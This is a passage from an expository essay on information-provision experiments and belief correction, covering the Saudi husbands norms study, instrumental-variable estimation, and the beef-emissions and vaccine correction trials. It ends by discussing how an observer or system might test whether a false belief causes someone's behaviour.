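A teacher might lower her rating of the learning-styles claim from 95 to 40 and still prepare separate activities for "visual" and "auditory" pupils, because her school requires them or because the children enjoy them. To test whether the belief had been guiding her teaching, researchers could predict that she will stop sorting pupils by learning style after the correction, then compare her lesson plans a month later with those of teachers who had talked to the AI about firefighters.

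## Information experiments that changed choices

Economists also correct people's beliefs, but they more often record a choice afterwards, such as whether someone looks for a job. Most of these *information experiments* have four steps:

1. Ask people what they believe about some fact, such as what graduates earn.
2. Give a randomly chosen half of them the true figure.
3. Ask everyone again.
4. Observe a choice that should depend on the belief.

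Asking people what they believe before correcting them lets researchers predict who will change and in which direction. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, give the example of a study by Cruces and colleagues that told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had overestimated their position and others had underestimated it, so the same kind of information should move the two groups in opposite directions.

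Not every study includes all four steps. Most experiments of this kind in developing countries measure behaviour but not beliefs. Haaland and colleagues think that asking about beliefs would help explain why some information campaigns change behaviour and others don't.

### What Saudi husbands thought other husbands thought

In a national survey in Saudi Arabia in early 2018, only 4 per cent of young married men had a wife who worked outside the home. Husbands there commonly have the final say on whether their wives work, so an observer might conclude that most of these men disapprove of wives working outside the home.

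For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home." Each man then guessed how many others in his session had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low, although the average participant knew about half of the others in the room.

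The researchers showed a random half of the men a chart of how many people in their session had agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service, which would send her weekly listings of jobs outside the home.

The chart corrected a factual belief about what other men thought, not anyone's view of whether women should work. If fear of disapproval was holding some husbands back, those who had underestimated their neighbours' support should become more willing to sign up.

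| | Signed up without seeing the chart | Signed up after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Men who had guessed too low | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| Men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% |

(The second row includes a few men who had guessed exactly right.)

We would expect this pattern if the false belief mattered. But only 126 men had guessed too high, and the difference between the two groups' responses to the chart was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The study is therefore good evidence that the chart increased sign-ups, but weaker evidence that it did so only among men with the false belief.

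Three to five months later, surveyors phoned the men again and got usable answers from about three-quarters of them. Among those who had seen the chart, 16.2 per cent said their wife had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 per cent of the others. The figures for interviews were 5.8 and 1.1 per cent. Wives of men who had seen the chart were also slightly more likely to have a job outside the home (9.4 per cent against 7.4), but the study was too small to show whether the chart had affected employment.

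The men who had seen the chart also still gave higher estimates of support for women working outside the home. They guessed that 57 per cent of people in their neighbourhood would support it, while the other men guessed 44 per cent. This is the only direct evidence that the chart changed their beliefs, because the researchers didn't ask them to guess again on the day they saw it.

Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effect of the lasting change in belief from that of the job service, which may have led some wives to apply simply by sending them listings. But the service doesn't explain why men who had seen the chart were also more likely to say they would sign their wives up for driving lessons (76 per cent against 65).

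In a further experiment, the researchers worked with a survey company that was recruiting about 300 women for a one-day job. The women could interview people by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before the women chose, the company told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18 to about 33 per cent. Company records show that the share who turned up for it rose from 15 to about 26 per cent.

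The misperception doesn't seem limited to these samples. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates it among male and female students at a university in Riyadh, although their answers followed a different pattern on questions about effects on the family.

### From the effect of a message to the effect of a belief

The sign-up rates show how much the chart changed behaviour. To estimate how much a belief changes behaviour, economists divide one effect by another. If Z is the random message, X is the belief and Y is the choice, then

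effect of X on Y = (effect of Z on Y) / (effect of Z on X)

The simplest form of instrumental-variable estimation divides the change in behaviour by the change in belief. Suppose a navigation system sends a random half of its drivers a notice about how long the bridge route takes (the numbers here are invented). Drivers who get the notice expect a journey of 24 minutes on average, and 32 per cent cross the bridge. The others expect 30 minutes, and 20 per cent cross. The notice has reduced the expected time by 6 minutes and increased crossing by 12 percentage points. Dividing 12 by −6 gives −2, so each extra minute that drivers expect lowers the share who cross by about two points.

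Comparing drivers who already expect a short journey with drivers who expect a long one would be easier, but it might partly measure how much they like the bridge. People who like it may use it more and so know how quick it is. Fuster and Zafar note that randomly assigning the message avoids this problem. Random assignment also helps when people's answers measure their beliefs inexactly, which would otherwise make the effect look smaller than it is.

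Doing the same division for the Saudi men would attribute to the belief any applications that came from the job listings. After a few months, the chart had raised applications by 10.4 percentage points and perceived support among neighbours by 12.7 points, which gives about 0.8 points more applications for each point of perceived support. Vilfort and Zhang, in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, cite the Saudi study as an example of research on the effects of information rather than the effects of beliefs.

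### What else the message might have changed

The division works only if the message affects the choice solely through the belief in question, a requirement that economists call the *exclusion condition*.

A message might work by *priming*, which means bringing a subject to mind without changing what anyone believes about it. The researchers in the Saudi study reduced this risk by asking all the men about women's work before showing anyone the chart. Researchers can also check whether a message has larger effects on people whose beliefs were further from the truth. Haaland and colleagues say economists often treat this pattern as evidence against priming, since a reminder should work whether or not people were wrong. In the Saudi study, larger corrections did lead to more sign-ups, although this result was only borderline significant in some analyses.

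Another solution is an *active control* design, which gives both groups a message about the same subject. In an experiment by Roth and Wohlfart that Vilfort and Zhang describe, some households read an optimistic forecaster's estimate of the chance of a recession and others read a pessimistic forecaster's. Both groups were thinking about recessions, so a difference in their later plans is more likely to come from what they now expected. In a *passive control* design, like the one in Riyadh, the control group gets no message.

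The wish to please researchers can affect choices as well as survey answers, which economists call an *experimenter demand effect*. A man who learns that his neighbours approve of working wives, and is immediately offered a job service for his own wife, may well guess what the study is about. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the survey anonymous and presenting it as a general study of the labour market. He also had to give up the gift card to choose the job service.

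Economists often use later surveys to rule out demand effects, assuming that people won't still be trying to please a researcher weeks later. The Saudi follow-up is less convincing because the surveyor began each call by reminding the man of the experiment and then relied on what he said about his wife. The records of women who turned up for work in the malls are better evidence, though some of the women may have taken the company's message as a hint about which job it wanted to fill.

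Learning a true fact can also change a person's other beliefs. A man who finds out that his neighbours support working women might conclude that plenty of firms would hire his wife, and sign her up for that reason. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues had the men estimate how many private firms had separate sections for women and men, as the law required for mixed workplaces. The chart raised these estimates only slightly. Among men who hadn't seen it, the estimates didn't predict who signed up once the researchers controlled for other differences between the men. Expectations about employers therefore probably don't explain the result.

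The chart may have changed some men's own opinions too. Sign-ups rose by about 11 points among the 65 men who had originally opposed women working outside the home, but that group was too small for a reliable estimate. Nobody asked these men for their opinion again, so it is unclear whether they came round to the majority view or kept their opinion and acted differently to fit in. The chart didn't change all of the men's beliefs about their neighbours, since it had no effect on what they thought their neighbours believed about the minimum wage.

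All of this assumes that the chart was true and that the men hadn't just claimed to support working women. The researchers tested this in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some saw three statements about the labour market, others saw the same three plus the statement about women, and both groups said only how many they agreed with. Nobody had to reveal his view of any single statement, but the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the extra one. It came to 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

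Researchers usually measure one feature of a belief, such as the average journey time a driver expects, and Vilfort and Zhang point out that the calculation assumes her choice depends on that feature alone. A notice might leave her estimate at 24 minutes but make her much surer of it. If she starts crossing because she no longer worries about being late, researchers who measure only her estimate will miss the change in her belief.

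### Evidence that changed donations

*Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 576 people that tracked both their beliefs and their choices. In one, 183 people rated the accuracy of 16 statements about health, half of them true. They then divided a $100 donation among 16 campaigns, each meant to raise awareness of one of the statements. One campaign, for example, was about the danger of leaving a child's wandering eye untreated.

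Next, everyone read which statements were true according to scientific studies, rated them again and could change their donations. People whose belief in a statement rose tended to give more to its campaign, and people whose belief fell tended to give less.

The donations cost the participants nothing, and the campaigns were fictitious. In the other experiment, 393 Democrats and Republicans could keep any part of a real $10 instead of donating it. The statements were political, such as the claim that millions of American children had witnessed a shooting in the past year. Changes in belief again went with changes in donations, but when the researchers analyzed the parties separately, they found this only for Democrats on topics that Democrats cared about. They call for replication before anyone relies on this party difference. With only 137 Republicans, a weak link among them would also have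 been hard to detect.

These experiments come close to the correction test because they measure both the belief and the choice before and after the correction. Their main weakness is the lack of a control group, since everyone got the evidence. Some people may also have moved their money because they realised what the study was looking for.

The researchers estimated that changes in belief accounted for about a third of the evidence's effect on health donations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 to 50 per cent. The ratings may have measured people's beliefs too roughly to account for more, or the evidence may have affected donations in other ways, which would violate the exclusion condition. Vlasceanu and colleagues acknowledge that this method, mediation analysis, is a disputed way to identify causes. The researchers chose the evidence but not the changes in belief, so something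 else about a person may have influenced both her ratings and her donations.

### When the same fact moves people in opposite directions

The division has another problem when a message raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. Suppose a notice says that the bridge route takes 20 minutes, and every driver who reads it believes it. Before the notice, 60 per cent of drivers expected 30 minutes and 40 per cent expected 15. Expecting a longer journey makes all of them less likely to cross, by 1 percentage point per minute in the larger group and by 4 points in the smaller one. (These numbers are invented too.)

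| Drivers | Change in expected time | Change in crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who had expected 30 minutes | −10 minutes | +10 points |
| 40% who had expected 15 minutes | +5 minutes | −20 points |
| All drivers, on average | −4 minutes | −2 points |

Dividing −2 by −4 gives +0.5, which suggests that drivers are more likely to cross if they expect a longer journey, when in fact every one of them is less likely to.

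This happens because expected time fell on average, so the calculation treats every driver's estimate as having fallen. The drivers who had expected 15 minutes raised their estimates, so their response enters the average with the wrong sign, which statisticians call negative weight. To rule this out, researchers need *monotonicity*, meaning that all the beliefs the message changes move in the same direction.

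Active control designs can satisfy this condition more easily. If one group reads a high forecast and the other a low one, and people trust both equally, anyone would end up with a higher estimate after the high forecast than after the low one.

With a passive control group, researchers must account for whether the message should raise or lower each person's estimate. Vilfort and Zhang examined four common ways of doing this and found that two can still give some people negative weight. Both use people's earlier beliefs to predict how the message will change their minds, but they also include a separate term for receiving the message. With that term, the method can predict that someone will lower her estimate when the message actually leads her to raise it.

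Vilfort and Zhang recommend leaving the term out. Researchers can then use either the gap between the message and each person's prior belief, or only the direction of that gap. If people revise towards the message, nobody gets negative weight. For the drivers, the effect is −1.75 points per minute using the direction and about −1.43 using the gap, and both have the right sign.

Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed an experiment on how firms' expectations of economic growth affect their business decisions. The two methods they recommend gave effects one-third to two-thirds as large as the original estimates for three of the outcomes. For one outcome, the result was no longer statistically significant.

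Even an estimate without negative weights describes some people better than others. The average effect across all the drivers is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−4) = −2.2 points per minute, which is larger in magnitude than either corrected estimate. The corrected estimates are smaller because they give more weight to drivers who revised their beliefs more, and in this example those drivers care less about time.

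Real data seem to show the same pattern. Vilfort and Zhang mention independent work by Balla-Elliott that aims to estimate the average effect of beliefs with everyone weighted equally. In a reanalysis of six published studies, this approach increased the estimated effect in five and more than doubled it in two. People whose choices depended less on their beliefs had revised those beliefs more.

People who already knew the fact or didn't believe the message have no weight in the standard estimates, because their beliefs didn't change. An information experiment can therefore show that a belief matters to the people it persuaded, but not how those who rejected the message would have acted if they had accepted it.

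### Two answers that should have been the same

An experiment can also go wrong by measuring a belief that didn't drive the choice. For *Which Beliefs?*, Heffetz and Ishai (2021) collected almost 14,000 survey responses from American adults between March and August 2020. Participants estimated how many people in their state had been infected with COVID-19 so far, and how many would have been infected a month later. The difference gives the share of the state's population that they expected to be infected that month. They also estimated the average chance that a person in their state would be infected that month.

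If 1 per cent of the population will be infected, the average person has a 1 per cent chance of infection, so the estimates of chance should match the estimates from case numbers. But the estimates of chance were on average 79 times as high, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.13). The gap remained large even when one question came straight after the other.

The case estimates, at about half the official figures, were more accurate than the estimates of chance, which were far too high. But the case estimates had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of protective measures people said they took, such as washing their hands more often, while the estimates of chance had a correlation of 0.20. The tenth of participants with the lowest estimates of chance, 0.2 per cent on average, reported taking an average of 4.0 of the nine measures in the main analysis, compared with 5.8 for the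 tenth with the highest estimates, 66 per cent on average.

Suppose a health department noticed that people underestimated case numbers, told them the correct figures, and watched for more handwashing. If these correlations reflect causes, handwashing would change little, even though people had been wrong about the numbers.

Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers asked. In a second survey, with 1,530 people, Heffetz and Ishai asked instead what percentage of the state's population would be infected. The answers became much too high, like the estimates of chance, and predicted protective behaviour about as well as those estimates did. So it isn't clear that people had one belief about cases and another about risk. They may have been expressing a general level of worry whenever they answered in percentages. The estimates of chance were fairly stable for people who took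 the survey twice, which would fit either general worry or a lasting belief.

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a randomised experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw expert estimates of how infectious the virus was. The estimates partly corrected their exaggerated beliefs. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to protect themselves, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. A separate study by Heffetz and Ishai didn't correct anyone's beliefs and relied on people's own reports of what they did.

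An observer who had expected frightened people to be more careful would therefore have predicted the wrong change. Someone with a belief about infection must also consider whether precautions work before she can decide what to do. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) proposes that people need to make this kind of inference before a belief can affect their behaviour, and that this is one reason beliefs and behaviour are often only weakly associated.

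### Asking first or watching first

In all these experiments, the researchers asked people what they believed. The answers could be unreliable, but the researchers didn't have to infer the belief from the behaviour they were trying to explain. A machine that attributes beliefs starts with the behaviour. If it observed only that few Saudi wives worked outside the home, it could easily infer that their husbands disapproved, and it would have no reason to show the husbands a chart of their neighbours' opinions.

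Suppose it did attribute the right false belief, and showed the chart to all 500 men without asking them to guess first. About 75 per cent of them belonged to the group that had guessed too low (again counting the few who were exactly right). In that group, 33.5 per cent signed up after seeing the chart, compared with 28.2 per cent of the men who had guessed too high. By Bayes' rule, if a man signs up, the probability that he had underestimated his neighbours' support is

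(0.75 × 0.335) / (0.75 × 0.335 + 0.25 × 0.282) ≈ 0.78

His signing up raises the probability that he held the false belief only from 75 to 78 per cent, because men without that belief were nearly as likely to sign up. The machine would have stronger evidence if it had also seen him turn down the job service before he saw the chart. Many of the men who had guessed too high would have signed up when first offered the service, while the chart would have given a man worried about his neighbours a new reason to change his mind.

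## Corrections that are refused or accepted without effect

About two-thirds of the Saudi husbands who had underestimated their neighbours' support for working women still turned down the job service after seeing the chart. Some may not have believed the chart, while others may have believed it but had another reason to refuse, such as a wife who didn't want a job. The researchers didn't ask the men to guess again that day, so the refusals alone can't show which men believed the chart.

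The driver's route is just as ambiguous. She may think the notice is out of date and still believe the bridge is closed. She may accept that it is open but prefer the long road. Or she may read in the notice that the bridge reopened after a safety inspection, wonder what the inspectors were looking for, and avoid the city's other bridges too. A system that predicted she would cross is wrong in all three cases, but each case has different implications for the attribution.

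| What she does with the correction | Her belief afterwards | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses it | Unchanged | The attribution may be right, and the test was uninformative |
| Accepts it and carries on | Corrected | She may have held the belief, but it wasn't what kept her on the long road |
| Accepts it and moves the other way | Corrected | The notice did something besides correct her |

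### Refusing the correction

People may refuse a correction because they distrust the source. They may also engage in *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. For example, they may look harder for flaws in a report that embarrasses their own party.

Kossowska and Knorr (2026), in *Facts Won't Save Us*, describe experiments that Kossowska's group published in 2025, with people from across the political spectrum in Poland. A randomly chosen group read strong arguments against their positions on neutral subjects and on political ones, such as abortion and immigration. The control group spent the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone then rated how strongly they still held their earlier beliefs.

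Ratings in the control group barely changed. Among people who read the arguments, those near the middle of the left-right scale changed their ratings most and those near either end changed them least, especially on political subjects. In an earlier set of experiments with only strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing people, both sides revised their beliefs by about the same amount.

If someone with strong political views keeps her belief after a correction, that may be weak evidence against the attribution. But a position on abortion is at least partly a value, and facts can't correct a value. The Polish experiments therefore show more about resistance to arguments than about resistance to corrections.

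Political extremity also seems to be a poor guide to whether a particular person will resist correction. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, 2025) reports two American studies with 6,181 people in total. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree test their theories together. The studies measured rigidity as a failure to revise beliefs in line with evidence, and found only very weak links between extremism and rigidity. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average conservative was more rigid than about 52 per cent of liberals.

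By contrast, surveys that followed people in the United States and the Netherlands over time found that those with extreme political attitudes changed their views on policy more often than moderates did, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Regression to the mean could explain some of this, and nobody corrected the respondents, so the surveys don't contradict the Polish experiments. But they make it harder to assume that someone with extreme views won't change her mind.

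Values can affect factual beliefs even when nobody is arguing. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an online experiment conducted in January 2020 with 1,863 Americans. One group of 375 stated their factual beliefs in six areas, including migration, animal welfare and abortion. Another group of 385 first said how far they agreed with value statements on the same subjects.

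Overall, the two groups gave almost the same factual answers. But when the researchers took political preferences into account, they found that people who had just thought about their values gave answers closer to the average for their own political camp. This happened on both the left and the right, although nobody had learned anything new. People didn't adjust their beliefs when they knew they would soon have to decide whether to donate to related charities, or when they had the chance to influence someone else's donation.

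This experiment included no corrections, so it doesn't show that people refuse them. It does suggest that they might refuse because giving up a factual belief can leave a value with less support. It also raises a practical problem for the correction test, since asking a person about her values just before correcting her may shift the belief the correction is meant to change.

### Accepting the correction and carrying on

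*Correcting Consumer Misperceptions about CO2 Emissions* (Imai, Pace and colleagues, 2024), one of the most thorough experiments in this area, found that correcting people's beliefs about beef's emissions did not lead them to buy less beef. An observer might have expected it to, because most people greatly underestimate how much beef contributes to climate change and many are willing to pay to reduce emissions.

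In an initial survey, 1,022 Americans estimated how many miles someone would have to drive to produce the same emissions as various products. For seven ounces of beef, the scientific figure was about 68 miles and the median guess was 5. For the same amount of poultry, the figure was about 7 miles and the median guess was 2.5.

The participants also chose between money for themselves and payments to offset emissions. On average, they gave up more money to offset larger amounts, although the increase slowed as the amounts grew. They gave up an average of $6.30 more to offset 20 miles' worth of emissions than to offset 5 miles' worth, and only $20.80 more to offset 200 miles' worth than 5.

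For each person, the researchers used these answers to calculate how a correction should affect her:

predicted effect = cost to her of the true emissions − average cost to her of the emissions she expects

Here "cost" means how much a person minds causing the emissions, in dollars. The calculation allows for people who don't care or are already right. The result works like a price increase, so a large positive number means she should want the product less. The average was large for beef and close to zero for poultry.

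The researchers then recruited 2,081 other Americans who ate meat and offered them ten sirloin steaks or ten chicken breasts from an online butcher, worth $100 either way. Participants chose repeatedly between the meat and different amounts of money, which showed how much they valued the meat. One in 20 received what they had chosen in one of these decisions.

Before choosing, a random half of the participants learned the emissions from the meat on offer, and the other half saw random numbers. Everyone also read about the emissions from a beer and a flight, so that both groups would have climate change in mind.

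Among the 1,048 people who were offered beef first, 93 per cent had underestimated its emissions. The true figure was 155 miles per pound, and the median participant's guess was 153 miles too low. After learning the figure, 65 per cent gave exactly the right answer when the researchers asked again. But the group that learned the figure valued the steaks at about $35 on average, compared with $32 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). They were also no more likely to say they intended to eat less beef. The value of the chicken didn't change significantly either, as the researchers had predicted.

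A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. Here the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of $1.74 to a rise of about $7.20. Imai and colleagues note that $1.74 is less than 2 per cent of the meat's market price. It is about 5 per cent of what people were willing to pay, which is still small given how wrong most of them had been.

The researchers also checked rival explanations. The result was still null among people who raised their estimates after learning the figure, those who considered climate change a severe problem, and those who ate beef at least three times a week. People might also have concluded that all meat was equally bad, which would have given them no reason to switch from beef to chicken. After learning about beef, 63 per cent overestimated the emissions from poultry, and 48 people gave the exact figure they had just read for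 beef. But taking these beliefs into account made no difference, and neither did telling people about poultry before offering them beef.

Most likely, people did underestimate the emissions, but this wasn't why they bought beef. Few people have ever converted a steak into car miles, and the middle half of the guesses in the survey ranged from 1 mile to 20, so many participants may have made up a number because the researchers asked for one. That would be closer to ignorance than to a false belief.

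In a second experiment, the researchers ended the original survey by telling some participants the emissions from a random selection of products. Two weeks later, people who had learned about beef still gave higher estimates for it, though most remained too low. Some participants said they had cut down on beef, but those who had learned about beef were no more likely to say so than those who had learned only about other products. Without that comparison, the reported change could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the correction.

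People who had learned about a product were 5 percentage points more likely to report cutting down on it than people who had learned nothing about any product. With only that control group, the researchers might have concluded that correcting beliefs works. But the comparison with people who learned about other products suggests that information about any product had this effect, perhaps by reminding people of climate change or implying that they ought to do something about it.

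An accepted correction may also have little effect because it targets the wrong belief. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, researchers used language models to ask people about a deeply held attitude and the belief most central to it (the focal belief). Some participants then read an argument against this belief. Others read an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text.

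Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect was still there a week later. But arguments against the focal belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. If someone buys steak for its taste and price, its emissions may be relevant but not central to her decision. An assistant could ask her which belief matters most before correcting anything, although she may be wrong about her own reasons.

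### Accepting the correction and moving the other way

In June and July 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, surveyed 1,759 American parents twice, usually about 12 days apart. The first survey measured their attitudes to vaccines. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of five groups:

- One group read evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine doesn't cause autism, almost word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.
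- Three groups got material on the dangers of the diseases: a description of symptoms, a mother's story about her baby's stay in hospital with measles, or pictures of sick children.
- The control group read about the costs and benefits of feeding birds.

The researchers expected the correction to backfire among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, making them believe the false claims more strongly and become less willing to vaccinate.

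Belief that vaccines cause autism fell after the correction. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 5.1 per cent of those who received the correction strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism, compared with 8.9 per cent in the control group. But only 45 per cent of the corrected parents in this third said they would be very likely to give the MMR vaccine to a future child, compared with 70 per cent in the control group. Parents with more favourable attitudes showed no significant change, and most of them already intended to vaccinate.

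The estimated fall from 70 to 45 per cent is imprecise because this third contained only 678 parents, divided among five groups. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.20 to 0.64) implies that the true figure after the correction could be anywhere from roughly 32 to 60 per cent. The researchers asked about a hypothetical child and didn't check whether anyone was vaccinated.

Also, some of the parents who became less willing to vaccinate may not have accepted the correction about autism. The correction's effect on belief did not differ significantly between the three attitude groups, so the researchers estimated one effect for everyone. The 5.1 per cent figure therefore depends partly on the answers of parents who liked vaccines.

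Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the correction led these parents to think of other concerns about vaccines to defend their attitudes. This is plausible, but the study didn't ask parents what they were thinking about. The one other concern it measured was serious side effects from the MMR vaccine, and parents who read the correction were, if anything, slightly less worried about those. The parents may have thought of a concern the study didn't measure, or just resented the message.

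Suppose a machine had attributed the belief that vaccines cause autism to every parent with doubts about vaccines. Even among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, fewer than one in ten in the control group strongly agreed with that claim. For most of these parents, a firm belief in the autism link can't have been the reason for their doubts, so removing it could not have removed the doubts.

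Later evidence on this result is mixed. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (2017) also tested a passage correcting the autism claim. Overall, the passage had no significant effect on intentions to vaccinate, whereas in the 2011 trial it had reduced them. The comparison is less direct for parents with negative attitudes, who accounted for the earlier drop. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) gives less support to corrections in general. It reports that three ways of promoting vaccination failed, including a booklet that set ten myths beside the facts in almost the same words as the World Health Organization's website.

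### How common backfire is

People use *backfire* both for a correction that strengthens the false belief and for one that changes behaviour in the wrong direction, whatever its effect on the belief. The vaccine correction seems to have done only the second.

Corrections rarely seem to strengthen the average person's false belief. Nyhan and colleagues predicted this effect in the parents most likely to show it, but didn't find it. Arguments against people's focal beliefs weakened those beliefs, and Corbett and Tangen's conversations weakened the misconception each person held most strongly. In the Polish experiments, people at the political extremes changed their minds less than moderates, but the corrections didn't strengthen their false beliefs.

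Two of the other messages in the vaccine trial did strengthen false beliefs. After the mother's story, an estimated 13.8 per cent of parents in the least favourable third thought serious side effects very likely, compared with 7.7 per cent in the control group. The pictures of sick children increased agreement that vaccines cause autism, though the result was barely significant. Neither message addressed vaccine safety, so these weren't failed corrections. They may have made parents more anxious about their children's health in general, including about vaccines.

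Averages can hide a minority who moved the wrong way, but chance variation in ratings makes those people hard to count. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and chance adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 20 points (invented numbers). About 31 per cent of people will then give a higher rating after the correction than before it, even though it worked equally well on all of them. An observer studying one person could easily mistake such a rise for backfire. To show that backfire happens, researchers would need to find more increases than chance can explain.

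There is less evidence on how often corrections change behaviour in the wrong direction, since many studies measure only beliefs. The vaccine trial is a clear warning that this can happen, but it is a poor basis for expecting it, because it is a single imprecise result that a later experiment didn't reproduce. People in the beef experiment valued the steaks slightly more after learning about the emissions, but chance explains this well enough that it shouldn't be called backfire.

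### Finding out whether someone accepted the correction

Measuring the belief again is the obvious way to tell a refused correction from an accepted one. In the beef experiment, this showed that most people could give the right figure. The Saudi researchers knew much less on the day of their experiment. But participants in the beef experiment had just picked the correct number from three options, and they weren't paid for accuracy the second time, so they may have repeated the figure without believing it.

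A less direct question may help. The navigation system could ask the driver how long she thinks the trip across the bridge would take this evening. If she still thinks the bridge is closed, she may say that she can't get across. But the question could also make her consider the bridge for the first time in months.

Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers, which gives them a reason to think carefully rather than just express a loyalty. In their survey, Imai and colleagues paid about $5 for an estimate within 5 per cent of the scientific figure. But a participant who thinks the scientists are wrong can still earn the money by repeating their figure, so earning it shows that she knows the figure, not that she accepts it.

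A better test would base the payment on something that the source of the correction doesn't decide. For example, the driver could choose between $5 for certain and $10 if a colleague drives across the bridge at six o'clock. If she takes the $5, she probably thinks his chance of getting across is below one-half, unless she dislikes gambling. This works for bridges because anyone can go and look, but it wouldn't work for the emissions from beef, since the only way to settle that bet is to ask the scientists the person doubts.

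Another remedy is to test the person's trust in the source with a neutral fact. Before mentioning the bridge, the system could tell the driver that her usual petrol station has moved and see whether she goes to the new address. If she ignores this, distrust is a likely explanation for anything she does after the notice about the bridge.

Passing such a test proves less, because people may trust a source on one subject and not on another. A parent might follow a health agency's advice on food poisoning but reject what it says about vaccines. The vaccine researchers asked parents how much they trusted various health professions and institutions, and the answers didn't consistently predict how parents responded to the messages. The messages didn't name the CDC as their source, so trust in it had little chance to affect those responses. Imai and colleagues asked whether people trusted the researchers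 to really send the meat. That helps to show that the choices were sincere, but not that people believed the emissions figures.

If distrust is the problem, the observer can change the source. Nyhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents said they trusted their child's doctor most for information on vaccine safety, and they suggest testing whether paediatricians would be more persuasive. If a parent rejects a fact on a website but accepts it from her doctor, the first correction's failure was uninformative and the attribution may still be right.

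But a doctor's credibility isn't the only thing that could change a parent's decision. She may agree to a vaccine because she doesn't want to disappoint someone she will see again next month, and she is also hearing the correction for the second time. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign both the source and the message, so that some parents talk to a doctor about vaccine safety and others talk to a doctor about something else. If vaccination increases equally in both groups, the correction didn't cause the increase.

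Attempts to make people less defensive can have side effects. In the self-affirmation experiment, some parents did an exercise meant to affirm their personal values, which might have made the correction easier to accept. But among parents with negative attitudes to vaccines who didn't read the correction, the exercise reduced intentions to vaccinate. When an exercise like this changes the outcome by itself, the result of a correction test is harder to interpret.

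### When resistance becomes an excuse

Resistance is real, but an observer who brings it in only after a prediction has failed can protect any attribution from failure.

Careful researchers can run into a milder version of this problem. In the 2025 Polish experiments, right-wing participants revised their beliefs slightly more than left-wing ones. Kossowska and Knorr suggest that right-wing beliefs may feel more secure in Poland, so people have less need to defend them. They could be right, but if right-wing participants had revised less, someone could have said they felt threatened. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure how threatened participants feel before showing them the arguments, and use that to predict who will revise their beliefs.

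An observer who wants to attribute a correction's lack of effect to resistance needs to have measured that resistance beforehand. *Beyond Content*, a study of 2,838 people in the United States, Poland and India, covered 50 political issues and found that people took more extreme positions when they considered an issue more important and felt more certain about it. An observer could quickly ask people to rate importance and certainty, but would still have to show that these ratings predict who refuses corrections, and not just who has extreme views.

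Brain activity is less useful for predicting who will resist correction. Kossowska and Knorr describe a study in which left-wing participants read arguments against their political beliefs in a brain scanner. Those who revised their beliefs least had more activity in a region associated with thinking about oneself. This may help explain resistance, but the scanner recorded the activity while the beliefs were already being challenged, which is too late for a prediction.

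The experiment by Barron and colleagues suggests that questions about resistance can also affect the belief. The vaccine researchers dealt with a similar risk by measuring attitudes in a separate survey, days before anyone read a correction. This is easy in a study but harder for a navigation system that has to correct a driver before she reaches the junction.

With an advance measure, resistance leads to a prediction that can fail. Suppose a system attributes the false belief about the bridge to 200 drivers. A neutral notice about petrol stations shows that half of them trust the system and half don't. All 200 then learn that the bridge is open (the numbers are invented):

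| | Trusting drivers who switch | Distrustful drivers who switch |
|---|---|---|
| If the attributions are right | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| If the attributions are wrong | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

If distrust is hiding the effect of the correction, the effect should appear among drivers who trust the system. If hardly any of them switch either, the observer can't explain this by distrust and has to consider that the attributions were wrong or that the belief wasn't causing the behaviour.

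A difference between the two columns isn't conclusive, because trusting drivers may also be more likely to follow any suggestion on the screen. The observer could check this by sending the notice to drivers who, according to the system, take the long road for the view. If trust makes just as much difference in this group, the difference probably reflects obedience.

With only one driver, the observer can at least decide beforehand how to interpret her response to the neutral notice. If she ignores the petrol station's new address, the observer should find a source she trusts before telling her about the bridge. If she follows the notice but then stays on the long road, distrust explains this much less well, and the observer should lower the probability that a false belief explains her route. If the observer won't lower it in either case, this test can't check the attribution, and the observer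 shouldn't cite her failure to change route as a sign of how firmly she holds the belief.

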